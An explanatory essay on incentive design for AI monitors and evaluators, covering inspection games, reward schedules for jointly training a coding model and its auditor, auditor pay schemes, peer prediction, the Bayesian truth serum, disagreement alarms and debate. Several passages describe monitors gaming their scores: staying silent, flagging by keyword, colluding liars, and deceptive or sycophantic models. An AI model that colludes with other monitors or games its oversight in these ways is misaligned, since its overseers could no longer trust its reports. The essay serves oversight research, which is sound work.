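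Without a charge for false alarms, an evaluator rewarded for catches reports too much, but in this game a larger charge makes the actor behave worse. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice*, a working paper, finds a similar trade-off in which stronger penalties for wrongful arrest can reduce false positives but increase crime. It also finds that weak penalties lower the quality of investigations, which weakens deterrence. That loss of quality can't occur in the inspection game, where audits are always correct.

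The formulas also assume that the evaluator decides whether to audit without looking at the work. A monitor that reads the code first will flag bad code more often than good code, and Agarwal and colleagues note that the equilibrium then has to be recalculated. People also don't follow the formulas exactly. In laboratory experiments they cite, higher penalties did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. Penalties may therefore still be useful, though reduced checking may offset some of their effect.

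### Evaluators that plan ahead

Agarwal and colleagues cite an economic result that goes against the third row of the table. In a version of the game where the inspector moves first, a larger reward for enforcing the law *increases* the number of offences. The two games differ in timing. In the game above, neither player sees the other's choice or can commit to one. An inspector who moves first can anticipate how offenders will respond, and may not want to deter them.

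A small example from *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) helps show why. The number of offences is 1 − p × T, where p is the probability of detection and T is the fine. Detections are p × (1 − p × T), which rises with p at first and then falls, because a strict inspector deters the people it would have caught. Detections peak at p = 0.5 with a fine of 1 and at p = 0.25 with a fine of 2. An inspector who wanted to maximize detections would therefore halve its effort when the fine doubled, and offences would stay at 0.5, as in the paradox of penalties.

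Now suppose the inspector earns a bounty for each detection but loses 0.5 for every offence, detected or not, because its managers blame it for them. If the fine is 1 and we ignore the cost of effort, a bounty of 1 makes p = 0.75 the inspector's best choice, and the offence rate is 25%. With a bounty of 2, its best choice is p = 0.625, and the offence rate rises to 37.5%. The inspector prevents fewer offences under the larger bounty because each offence is worth more to it.

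The same temptation exists in Agarwal and colleagues' game. With the original numbers, the actor misbehaves whenever it expects audits less than 30% of the time. If the evaluator committed to auditing 29% of actions, the actor would always misbehave and the evaluator would earn about 0.23 per action, compared with an average of zero in the mixed equilibrium.

In *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, Andreozzi (2010) studies one long-lived inspector facing many short-sighted offenders, and shows that even with no formal way to commit to an inspection rate, an inspector who looks ahead gets the same payoff as one who can commit. An audit firm that expects to work with the same developer for years fits this model fairly well. A monitor in training fits it less well if the developer trains it against a frozen copy of the actor, because its updates then reward catches on the current batch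 but not keeping future misbehaviour plentiful. This could change if a developer trained the monitor over long episodes in which the actor adapted.

### Why the equilibrium doesn't last

When both players learn by small steps, they tend to circle the equilibrium instead of settling there. Suppose the actor behaves well and nobody audits. With the original numbers, misbehaving would raise the actor's payoff by 0.3, so training pushes it to misbehave. Once it does, each audit raises the evaluator's payoff by 0.8, so the evaluator learns to audit. Misbehaving now lowers the actor's payoff by 0.7 on balance, so the actor learns to behave. Each audit then lowers the evaluator's payoff by 0.8, so the evaluator learns to stop auditing, and the cycle starts again.

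Starting at the equilibrium doesn't prevent this cycling. Both players are indifferent there, so nothing pulls them back after a small deviation. If the auditing rate drifts up from 30% to 35%, the actor improves, audits become unprofitable, the auditing rate falls past 30%, and the actor gets worse again. Agarwal and colleagues cite mathematical work showing that a broad family of learning rules can cycle in this way, and that mixed equilibria like this one cannot be stable and attracting under those rules.

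The principal wouldn't want the players to settle there anyway, because in the example the actor misbehaves half the time. It would prefer an actor that behaves well and an evaluator that rarely needs to audit. No fixed rewards make that combination an equilibrium if the actor gains from misbehaving. But language models change gradually during training, so a principal that keeps adjusting the rewards might be able to keep both players close to it.

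Agarwal and colleagues automate these adjustments with an outer loop. A controller picks one of eight *reward profiles*, each a list of rewards and penalties for both models. It holds the profile fixed while the models train, measures the result on held-out problems and then picks again. The default profile gives the evaluator a reward of 1 for a catch and a penalty of 1 for a false alarm. One alternative changes these values to 1.7 and 0.55, and another changes them to 0.75 and 1.7. Others change the actor's reward for declining to answer or the penalty for a missed bug.

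The controller scores each profile using a separate table of what the principal values. A correct answer that the evaluator leaves alone is worth 1, a caught error 0.5, a declined problem 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed error −1. The controller chooses the next profile by *Thompson sampling*. It keeps an average of the value that followed each profile, weighted towards recent rounds, adds random noise to each average and picks the highest. Profiles with fewer recent trials get more noise, so the controller keeps retrying them in case the models now respond differently.

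### Training a coder and its auditor together

Both models in the experiment started from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open-weight coding model. The actor receives a programming problem and either writes a Python solution or declines. The evaluator reads the problem and the solution, then either writes a one-line test that the code should fail if it has a bug, or stays silent. The benchmark's own tests determine whether the solution is correct. Training ran for 80 outer rounds, each with 75 steps for the actor and then 75 for the evaluator.

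On 200 held-out problems with eight attempts each, the share of outputs that gave a wrong answer fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. The share ended at 59.8% when the default profile stayed fixed, 60.8% with a fixed reward of 1 or 0, and 62.2% when only the actor was trained.

The run with the fixed default profile also seems to show the failure that the inspection game predicts. By round 46, its evaluator stayed silent 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain that correct solutions had become common and the rewards gave the evaluator too little reason to keep inspecting. But at the end of the run, about 60% of the actor's held-out outputs were still wrong attempts, so there were many errors left to catch.

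The penalty for malformed tests may explain as much of the silence. The default profile subtracts 2 from the evaluator's reward for a malformed test but nothing for staying silent about wrong code. If more than a third of its tests are malformed, writing a test lowers its reward on average, even if every other test catches a bug. The run with the 1-or-0 reward had no such penalty, and its evaluator stayed active. The two runs also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't establish the cause.

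It's also unclear how much the controller's choices contributed. It used the profiles almost equally, between 8 and 11 times each over the 80 rounds, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. Varying the rewards in any order may have been enough, and a run that picked profiles at random would have tested this. When the researchers varied how often the profile changed, keeping total training about the same, 40 long rounds worked better than 80, and 160 short rounds worked worse, probably because the models need time to adapt before the controller can judge a profile.

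Most of the improvement seems to have come from the actor learning when to decline. At the start of training, 62% of its outputs were wrong attempts. When the researchers prevented the trained actor from declining, it still failed on 58% of the held-out problems. It failed on 86% of the problems it would normally have declined, so it was declining mostly the right ones. Simpler training didn't produce this skill. When the researchers trained the actor alone and gave it a reward of 0.1 for declining, it declined 97.5% of the time, answered wrongly 1% of the time, and solved only 1.5% of the problems.

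The trained actor also made fewer errors on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems. Wrong attempts made up 56.75% of its outputs, compared with 84.00% under the fixed 1-or-0 reward. But it declined so often that it solved fewer problems overall, and its total value to the principal was lower than the original model's. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a balance between answering and declining that was wrong for the harder problems.

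The value table probably contributed as well, because it gives a caught error 0.5 and a declined problem only 0.1. If the evaluator catches more than about 73% of errors, an answer that is certain to be wrong has a higher expected value than an honest refusal. A principal that uses this method needs to check such comparisons first, because the controller will maximize whatever the table rewards.

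The experiment is less informative about how to train a good evaluator. Agarwal and colleagues paired actors and evaluators saved at different points in the adaptive run and measured the principal's value for each pair. Later actors generally did better, but the evaluators' average value peaked at 0.197 in round 22 and ended at 0.173. The best pair combined the final actor with the evaluator from round 22. The method still worked when a 3-billion-parameter model checked the 7-billion-parameter actor.

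Each variant was trained only once, so the reported error bars cover variation between problems, not between runs. The gap between 0.286 and 0.598 is wide enough that some of it would probably remain if the runs were repeated, but how much is unknown. Like *ExecuCritic*, the method depends on executable tests.

### Bounties and vigilant pay

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, study a similar problem in a market where private auditors check AI companies. A government wants the auditors to invest in good tools but can't tell which have done so. An auditor can be careful, which costs 1 and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, or careless, which costs nothing and catches nobody. The companies are racing to bring a product to market, and skipping safety work makes them faster. They see whether the auditor is careful before they decide whether to do that work.

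The government can offer a *bounty*, paid only when the auditor catches an unsafe company. Or it can offer *vigilant* pay, which the auditor receives unless it turns out to have missed unsafe behaviour. The table gives an auditor's profit under each scheme when the payment is 1.2, the main value in the paper.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, careful | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, careless |
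| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a careful auditor loses money in every row. A bounty of 3 would make careful auditing profitable if companies were always unsafe, but it wouldn't help in the bottom row. There, a careful auditor makes the companies safe, so it has nobody to catch and loses 1 however large the bounty is. Vigilant pay rewards the same auditor for the deterrence. Careful auditing is the better choice in the bottom row when the payment g satisfies

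g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²),

where r_h and r_l are the profits of careful and careless auditors before the payment, and p_l is the chance that a careless auditor catches an unsafe company. The square is there because the model pairs two competing companies, and if both are unsafe, the auditor has to catch both to keep its pay. Here the payment has to exceed 1. If a careless auditor caught half of the unsafe companies, it would have to exceed 1.33.

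Bova and colleagues then simulate a market of 50 auditors and 50 companies, which copy whichever of their peers earn more and occasionally experiment. They focus on cases where society would prefer companies to be safe but the race makes them unsafe. With bounties, no auditor invests in the long run and the companies remain unsafe. With vigilant pay, many auditors invest and unsafe behaviour falls but doesn't disappear. Unsafe behaviour persists partly because careless auditors earn 1 more than careful ones when companies are safe whatever the auditor does (top row of the table), so auditing gets worse until some companies return to cutting corners.

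Raising the payment produces more careful auditors, but not always where they are useful. When the payment is above about 2.8, careful auditing is profitable even if it deters nobody. Auditors then slow down companies when the risk is low and society would prefer speed, which Bova and colleagues call overregulation. They recommend keeping the payment modest unless an accident would do a lot of harm to people outside the company.

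These results are less favourable to bounties than those of the inspection game, where doubling the reward for a catch raised good behaviour to 69%. They differ because the actor in the inspection game doesn't know whether the evaluator will audit a particular action, so some misbehaviour continues and the evaluator can earn its reward. In Bova and colleagues' market, companies see the auditor's quality in advance and behave well exactly when a catch is likely. A principal that pays bounties therefore has a reason to keep its audits unpredictable, although it may be hard to hide how good an auditor's staff and tools are.

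*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), the published version, renames bounties "adversarial incentives" and tests smaller markets. Reducing the number of auditors to about 10 made no difference, but the payments helped less when there were only about 10 AI companies. Few companies build the most capable models, so the weaker result is probably more relevant to them.

Bova and colleagues also worry that auditors paid by bounty might invent or exaggerate violations, particularly when companies behave well and real violations are rare. A reputation system could create the same incentive without bounties if reporting violations raised an auditor's trust rating and higher ratings brought in more work. Like penalties for missed planted cases, vigilant pay would also need a charge for false alarms, which their model leaves out.

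### Finding the misses

Vigilant pay works only if misses are discovered. In Bova and colleagues' model, the government always finds out when an auditor lets an unsafe company through, and withdraws the payment. They acknowledge that this requires a government that understands the newest AI systems and can monitor companies independently.

Suppose instead that only a share m of misses comes to light. In the bottom row of the table, a careless auditor now loses its payment with probability m. Careful auditing saves the auditor m × g on average and costs 1, so the payment has to exceed 1/m. If one miss in ten comes to light, the payment has to exceed 10. Careful auditors would then earn at least nine times the cost of their extra care, which the government might find hard to justify. A fine on top of the lost payment would reduce the payment needed, but it might also drive auditors out of the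 market.

The government can find some of the misses without repeating every audit. Agarwal and colleagues propose a method for training models, which would also suit human auditors. A more expensive judge, such as a person or a panel, reviews everything the evaluator flags and a random share ρ of what it passes. The random selection happens after the evaluator gives its verdict, and neither the actor nor the evaluator learns of it in advance. The judge will therefore expose some of the misses even if the evaluator never flags anything. If ρ is 10% and the judge recognises 80% of the misses it sees, then m is 8%, and the payment has to exceed 12.5.

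The principal can also use the reviews to estimate how much bad work gets through overall, by counting each reviewed pass as 1/ρ passes. If ρ is 10%, each miss the judge finds counts as ten. A small review budget therefore makes the estimate noisy, and its accuracy also depends on the judge's. Agarwal and colleagues haven't tested this method experimentally. They warn that random review doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the penalty still has to outweigh what the actor gains from misbehaving.

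Random review also works less well when misbehaviour is rare. In Bova and colleagues' model, companies become unsafe when their auditor is careless, so there is always a miss to find. But an actor with frozen weights doesn't start misbehaving because its monitor has become careless. If 1% of its actions are harmful and m is 8%, a human reviewer who passes everything will be caught missing something on only one action in 1,250. The pay at risk would then have to exceed 1,250 times the cost of checking one action. Planted cases can reduce this figure because the principal decides how often they appear.

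Vigilant pay can also discourage auditors from correcting their own mistakes. An auditor that discovers a serious flaw in a model it has already approved loses its payment if it reports the flaw, and may keep the payment if it doesn't. The developer, which has already released the model, may also prefer silence and could bribe the auditor. The government could let auditors keep most of the payment when they promptly report flaws they missed. This would weaken the penalty for carelessness somewhat, but auditors are often in the best position to find those flaws.

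## Scoring evaluators when nobody knows the right answer

Planted cases and vigilant pay both depend on someone learning the truth about at least some verdicts, but nobody learns it for some of the work that evaluators review. No test suite can determine whether a software design will be easy to maintain, whether a long argument for a model's safety is sound, or whether an agent's odd explanation was an attempt to mislead. A principal that hires several evaluators can still compare their reports, and economists have studied when such comparisons alone make honest reporting the best strategy.

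### Why paying for agreement fails

Paying evaluators when their verdicts match, which is the obvious approach, can reward them for hiding problems they notice. Suppose two monitors read the same transcripts, 10% of which are harmful. Each notices something suspicious in 80% of the harmful transcripts and 10% of the harmless ones, and they make their errors independently. When one monitor notices something, there is only a 43% chance that the other has too, because more than half of these suspicions are mistaken. If the principal pays 1 for a match and the other monitor reports honestly, flagging the transcript earns 0.43 on average and passing it earns 0.57, so the monitor earns more by not reporting its suspicion.

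The other monitor faces the same choice, so both end up passing everything. Their verdicts then match every time, compared with 81% of the time if both report honestly, and neither has to read anything. Scoring evaluators on agreement rewards them for giving the answer they expect from each other, and when harm is rare that answer is nearly always "pass".

Agreement is weak evidence of correctness even when nobody is gaming it. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pooled many sampled answers from language models using methods similar to polling. Across five benchmarks, the pooled answers were not consistently more accurate than a single answer, even with 25 times as much computation.

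### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a better comparison in 2005. In *peer prediction*, the principal treats each report as a forecast of another evaluator's report and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. But the principal has to know the *common prior*, the probabilities that all the evaluators start from (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*).

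In the example, the principal would treat a flag as a forecast that the other monitor will flag with probability 43%, and a pass as a forecast of 12%. A monitor that noticed something suspicious expects the other to flag with probability 43%, so its expected Brier loss is 0.245 if it flags and 0.343 if it passes. For a monitor that noticed nothing, the expected loss is 0.103 if it passes and 0.201 if it flags. Honest reporting has the lower expected loss in both cases, as long as the other monitor is honest.

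But if the other monitor passes everything, the best response is to pass everything too. Both then lose 0.014 per transcript, compared with an average of 0.127 when both are honest. So honest reporting is an equilibrium under this rule, but both monitors score better in the equilibrium where they pass everything.

Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, works without the principal knowing the prior. Each evaluator gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each possible answer. An evaluator that gives answer k scores

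ln(x_k / g_k) + Σ x_j ln(y_j / x_j),

where x_j is the share of evaluators who gave answer j, y_j is this evaluator's prediction of that share, and g_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k. The first part is positive when an answer is more common than the group predicted. The second part reaches its maximum of zero when the evaluator's own prediction is exactly right. (The general formula allows any positive weight on the second part. A weight of 1 makes the whole group's scores add up to zero.)

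Suppose a large group of monitors like the two above reads a harmful transcript, and 80% of them flag it. The geometric mean of their predictions for that share is 33%, so flagging scores 0.88 on the first part and passing scores −1.14. On a harmless transcript, flagging scores −0.29 and passing scores 0.06. A monitor that noticed something suspicious puts the chance of harm at 47%, so it expects 0.26 from flagging and −0.50 from passing. It should therefore flag even though it thinks most others will probably pass, whereas rewarding agreement discouraged flagging in this situation.

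The guarantee holds for large groups whose members share a prior, but it has gaps. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that they will, everyone scores zero. A group that always reports the opposite of what it believes scores as high as an honest one, because nothing in the formula ties the word "flag" to harm. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce this inversion, because an instruction-tuned model starts out close to honest, and any mixture of honest and inverted reports along the way loses information and so scores lower.

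The researchers also used the serum as a training reward, to stop a small language model from changing its answers to suit the user. An evaluator with this habit reports what pleases whoever is paying. For each true/false question, the researchers sampled 64 responses from the model and treated them as the group of respondents, so they needed no answer key. When the user stated an opinion on the test questions, the model changed 4% of its answers after training, down from 23%, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. The test had only 100 questions, and the researchers trained each configuration once.

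The theory may not explain the result. Two versions of a related rule, the Robust Bayesian truth serum, also make honesty an equilibrium, yet neither reduced the flipping. A simpler rule that rewards rarer answers more and asks for no predictions did reduce it. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers reduces the flipping. Predictions still mattered within the original serum. When Mytsyk and colleagues dropped the second part of the score, the improvement disappeared and the model collapsed into giving one answer. So a proof that honesty is an equilibrium doesn't predict very well what a rule will do in training.

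### Scoring answers by how well they predict others

Monitors often write paragraphs instead of choosing from two labels, and evaluators can hardly predict what share of a group will write a particular paragraph. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have a separate language model make the predictions. Several *participant* models answer the same question. One of them acts as the *source*, whose answer earns the score, and another as the *target*. A further model, the *expert*, estimates the probability that the target would write exactly what it wrote, once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it. The source scores

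log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the expert's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the source earns ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If its answer misleads the expert and lowers the probability to 0.1, the source loses 0.69. The participants take turns in both roles with every expert, and each participant's final score is its average as a source. Targets earn nothing, but each participant's role is hidden from it, so it has no reason to answer differently as a target. The expert can earn a logarithmic score for its own predictions, though the experts weren't trained in the experiments.

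The expert reads three earlier questions with answers from both participants, labelled as the work of two students, Alice and Bob. It then sees a new question and Alice's answer, and the software calculates the probability the expert assigns to each successive word of Bob's actual answer.

The idea is that a well-informed source helps to predict a less informed target, just as someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. A poorly informed source can't help much in predicting a well-informed target. An answer can therefore score well without matching the target's, if the expert can infer the target's answer from it.

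### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior over everybody's answers, though the principal doesn't need to know that prior. Then there is an equilibrium in which participants answer honestly and experts report honest probabilities, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff.

The proof uses *mutual information*, which measures how much one answer reduces uncertainty about another. When everyone is honest, a source's expected score for each target is the mutual information between their two answers. Altering an answer can't increase this information, so no distortion raises the expected score. With the two monitors from the example and an expert that knows their error rates, honest reporting yields a score of about 0.040 per transcript. If both monitors pass everything, their verdicts are fully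 predictable in advance and they score zero. This corrects the flaw in the 2005 rule, which gave the lazy equilibrium a higher score than honest reporting.

As with the Brier score, the principal has to multiply these small payments to make reading worth the effort, which is again assumed to be 1 unit per transcript. If the other monitor reads honestly and the expert assumes that both do, a monitor that passes everything unread averages −0.012, so the multiplier has to exceed about 19. For two monitors that both read to earn more, after subtracting effort, than two that both pass everything, it has to exceed about 25.

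The second theorem drops the shared prior, which is unrealistic for models trained on different data. It assumes instead that the participants' and experts' priors are independent draws from the same population, and that beliefs within and across these priors don't vary without limit. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium if there are enough participants and enough experts. With probability at least 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε by lying when the number of each is at least

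(16(I₀ + L₀) / ε) × log((I₀ + L₀) / ε + |A| / δ),

where I₀ bounds how strongly one participant's answer bears on another's, L₀ bounds how far two agents can disagree about the probability of an answer, and |A| is the number of possible answers. Qiu and colleagues' interpretation is that a lie tailored to fool one expert stops paying when it has to fool a large and varied group.

With four possible answers, I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. (A step in the proof squares ε, which would raise the figure to about 18,000.) For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, the number of possible answers alone raises the requirement above a million. The condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, but the main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem can't explain its success.

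### Two types with different beliefs

Bergemann and colleagues use a similar score to govern what agents do as well as what they report. Their smallest example has two agents and a hidden state with two equally likely values. In one state, both agents are type H. In the other, one agent is H and the other is L, and either agent is equally likely to be the L. In code review, a proposed change would be sound half the time. Both monitors would find nothing wrong (H) with a sound change, and exactly one would find the fault (L) in an unsound one. Both monitors prefer to approve every change, but the principal wants only sound changes approved.

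An H type thinks the other monitor is H with probability 2/3. An L type is certain that the other is H. The principal knows these beliefs and uses those of the reported type to score each report. It doubles the probability that type gives to the other monitor's actual report, then subtracts the sum of that type's squared probabilities. This is a form of the Brier score in which higher is better. Reporting H scores 7/9 if the other monitor reports H and 1/9 if it reports L. Reporting L scores 1 and −1 in the same two cases.

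| True type | Expects from the truth | Expects from a lie | Gain from honesty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H | 5/9 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| L | 1 | 7/9 | 2/9 |

The reward also subtracts whatever a monitor gains from approving a change, and it imposes an infinite penalty on any action other than the one determined by the two reports. Both monitors then report honestly and act as the principal wants.

The gain of 2/9 is the squared distance between the two types' beliefs, (1/3)² + (1/3)², so the result requires the types to hold different beliefs about the other agent. If a careful monitor and a biased one expected the same reports from their colleague, the score couldn't separate them, because it would be the same whichever type they claimed to be. The rewards also have to be very large when beliefs differ only slightly. The principal has to multiply the score by at least M/d, where M is the most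 an agent could gain by lying and d is the smallest squared distance between the beliefs of any two types. If M is 1 and two types put the chance of a flag at 50% and 51%, d is 0.0002 and the multiplier has to be at least 5,000.

No employer could pay a person on that scale, but Bergemann and colleagues point out that a reward for an AI system need not cost money and can be as large as the designer likes. Larger rewards may not help much in training, though. Mytsyk and colleagues note that their training algorithm compares rewards within a group, so multiplying all of them by the same factor leaves the update unchanged. Larger rewards would not by themselves outweigh a preference the model already has.

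The example also has a second equilibrium. Suppose one monitor always reports L and the other always reports H, without reading anything. The first earns 1 every time, more than the average of 2/3 if both were honest, and would get only 7/9 by switching. The second earns 1/9 and would get −1 by switching. Neither monitor has a reason to switch, and the principal rejects every change, including the half that are sound. Bergemann and colleagues leave ruling out unwanted equilibria to future work.

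### What happened with language models

Qiu and colleagues tested their score on 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and general knowledge. They rewrote the questions to require free-form answers, and used the known answers only to measure the results.

In the training experiment, researchers first damaged Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones in 120,000 pairs. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the model's size. Choosing the preferred answers by a model judge's ratings worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

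Two details limit what we can conclude from this result. The scored answers came from four copies of the model, and only one had instructions to deceive, so most answers were honest. The same training also made little difference to models that had not been taught to lie. The method seems to have recovered knowledge the model already had rather than taught it anything new.

A second set of experiments compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model, with experts ranging from 135 million to 7 billion parameters. When the deceivers were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, direct judging identified the honest answers less accurately than random guessing. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and still worked when the participants were over 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A weak juror has to rely on the witness, so helpful and misleading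 witnesses earn very different scores, whereas a capable juror can mostly work out the answer alone and a witness makes little difference.

The pattern isn't uniform. In pairwise tests, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models, and one of the best results came from an expert larger than the participants. The scores also measured correctness poorly when the expert was fairly capable. Their correlation with correct answers was 0.19 for an expert with half a billion parameters, −0.04 for one with 3 billion and −0.16 for one with 7 billion. A 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues say such correlations tend to be low because correctness is all or nothing, but that wouldn't explain the negative ones.

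The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied widely by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method therefore did best where answers are often easy to check without it. A principal could test several possible experts on a small set of questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend, but that set would need to resemble the questions nobody can answer.

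The participants in these experiments answered exam-style questions and did not check anybody's work. The method could also apply to monitors, since a monitor's report on a suspicious transcript is a free-form answer too. But harm in transcripts is much rarer than wrong answers in an exam, and the two-monitor example suggests that when harm is rare, honest reports carry little information about each other.

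### When evaluators coordinate on something else

Honest reporting competes with every other rule that evaluators could follow. The most worrying rules rely on a feature of the work that is easy to check, because they produce varied and plausible verdicts with little effort. Suppose every monitor flags the transcripts that contain the word "delete", and these make up 17% of the total, the same share an honest monitor would flag. The table shows the average score per transcript under each rule.

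| Scoring rule | All honest | All pass everything | All flag "delete" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay for agreement | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| 2005 peer prediction (minus the Brier loss) | −0.127 | −0.014 | −0.067 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qiu and colleagues' score | 0.040 | 0 | 0.456 |

The last row assumes an expert that knows how often monitors flag and how often they match, but can't tell in advance which transcripts they will flag. Under that assumption, the keyword rule earns eleven times as much as honest reading. This doesn't contradict the first theorem, which covers only strategies that alter a participant's own honest answer. The theorem doesn't cover the keyword rule, which uses additional information that all the monitors share.

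An expert that reads the transcript and knows about the keyword rule would predict every verdict, so the monitors would earn nothing. Showing the expert earlier answers from the target helps for the same reason, because the baseline then accounts for any style common to all the target's answers. But a weak expert is less likely to notice what the monitors are responding to. The small experts that did best against deception may therefore be the easiest to exploit in this way, though the experiments didn't test this.

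Qiu and colleagues tested whether the score merely measures resemblance to an honest majority. They repeated the comparison with three honest and three deceptive models from different families, so that honest answers had neither a common style nor a majority. Peer prediction still improved as the size gap grew. The same happened with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. These results make mere similarity a less likely explanation, but none of the models had been trained to maximise the score, and training is where an easy-to-produce shared feature would be most likely to emerge.

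The theorems cover participants who deviate one at a time, and Qiu and colleagues say that collusion remains an open problem. In an appendix, they varied the number of liars among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single liar scored worse than the honest copies, but when two or three copies lied, the liars scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies kept their advantage when two copies lied, and the results were mixed when three did. Even then, a liar that switched to honesty while the others kept lying usually raised its own score. The liars shared an instruction to deceive but hadn't agreed on a particular lie. Agreeing on one would have made their answers much better predictors of each other.

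Evaluators can also be wrong together without intending to deceive, because models trained on similar data share misconceptions. On a benchmark of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Peer prediction rewards a shared misconception because it predicts other models' answers very well. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees that evaluators report their beliefs honestly but not that those beliefs are true. If every monitor has the same blind spot for one kind of sabotage, all of them can report honestly, score well and miss it.

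### What disagreement can prove

Disagreement supports a more modest conclusion that needs no assumptions about beliefs or equilibria. If two judges give different verdicts on the same case, at least one is wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this to a whole test. The principal sets a standard, such as being right on at least 90% of cases under each label. The method checks, for every possible tally of the true answers, whether all the judges could have met the standard. If no tally allows it, an alarm goes off.

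Suppose one monitor flags 20 of 1,000 transcripts and another flags 200. If the first caught at least 90% of the harmful transcripts, at most 22 are harmful. If the second passed at least 90% of the harmless ones, at most 888 are harmless, so at least 112 are harmful. Both can't be true, so at least one monitor misses its 90% standard, and the principal can work this out without reading a transcript.

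Corrada-Emmanuel's example uses 25 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers. A panel preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. GPT-4's counts were 4, 18 and 3. The paper reports that any accuracy standard above 46% would trigger the alarm, but the totals seem to allow a higher standard. If the correct counts were 6, 15 and 4, the panel could have been right on 5, 10 and 4 of these and GPT-4 on 4, 15 and 3, so both could have been right at least two-thirds of the time on every label. By this count, only a standard above two-thirds would trigger the alarm. Either figure is a loose upper limit on accuracy, since GPT-4 was right on only about 14% of the ties when measured against the votes of human experts.

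The alarm can't identify which judge is at fault or why. It also can't establish that a correct answer exists, which is a concern with preferences between chatbot answers because human experts in the larger dataset agreed only about 80% of the time. It never goes off when judges agree on the same wrong answers, so the monitors with a shared blind spot would not set it off. It works best as a reason to investigate, for example by sending the disputed cases to a more expensive reviewer. If the principal instead penalised monitors whenever the alarm went off, it would be rewarding agreement again, and monitors could keep the alarm silent by passing everything.

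## Rewarding critics for winning an argument

When two evaluators disagree, the principal learns only that at least one of them is wrong. It may learn more by having them argue in front of a judge and rewarding whichever one persuades the judge. In the simplest version, the actor answers a question, a *critic* argues that the answer is wrong, and the judge votes several times on whether to accept the answer. If the actor wins a share r of the votes, it earns r and the critic earns 1 − r. With six votes out of eight, the actor earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the game is *constant-sum* and each side gains what the other loses.

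The rewards don't require an answer key, but they depend on votes rather than on the truth. A critic is rewarded for exposing a real fault if the judge can recognise it, but also for inventing one if the judge can't tell the difference. What the actor learns depends on the difference in reward between a right answer and a persuasive wrong one. The table shows this difference in three hypothetical situations.

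| Situation | Right answer earns | Persuasive wrong answer earns | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No critic | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Critic always objects, judge usually recognises real faults | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Critic always objects, judge believes every objection | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

In the second row, invented objections take some votes away from right answers, but the actor gains five times as much from being right as it did without a critic. In the last row, it gains nothing from being right.

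### Arguments that are too hard to check

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models on a game in which two agents take turns making short statements and a human judges which of them gave the most true, useful information. The hope is that the dispute narrows until the judge can settle it directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. A critic claims that one function in a large change returns the wrong value. The coder traces the function, and the critic disputes a library call in the trace. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge now only has to check a version number.

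If both debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with modest resources can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. The judge doesn't have to read much either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which one debater writes out every elementary step of a calculation and the other points to a step it considers wrong. For a calculation of s steps, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, enough to locate the disputed step and check its result against its two inputs. For about a million steps, the limit is 23 bits.

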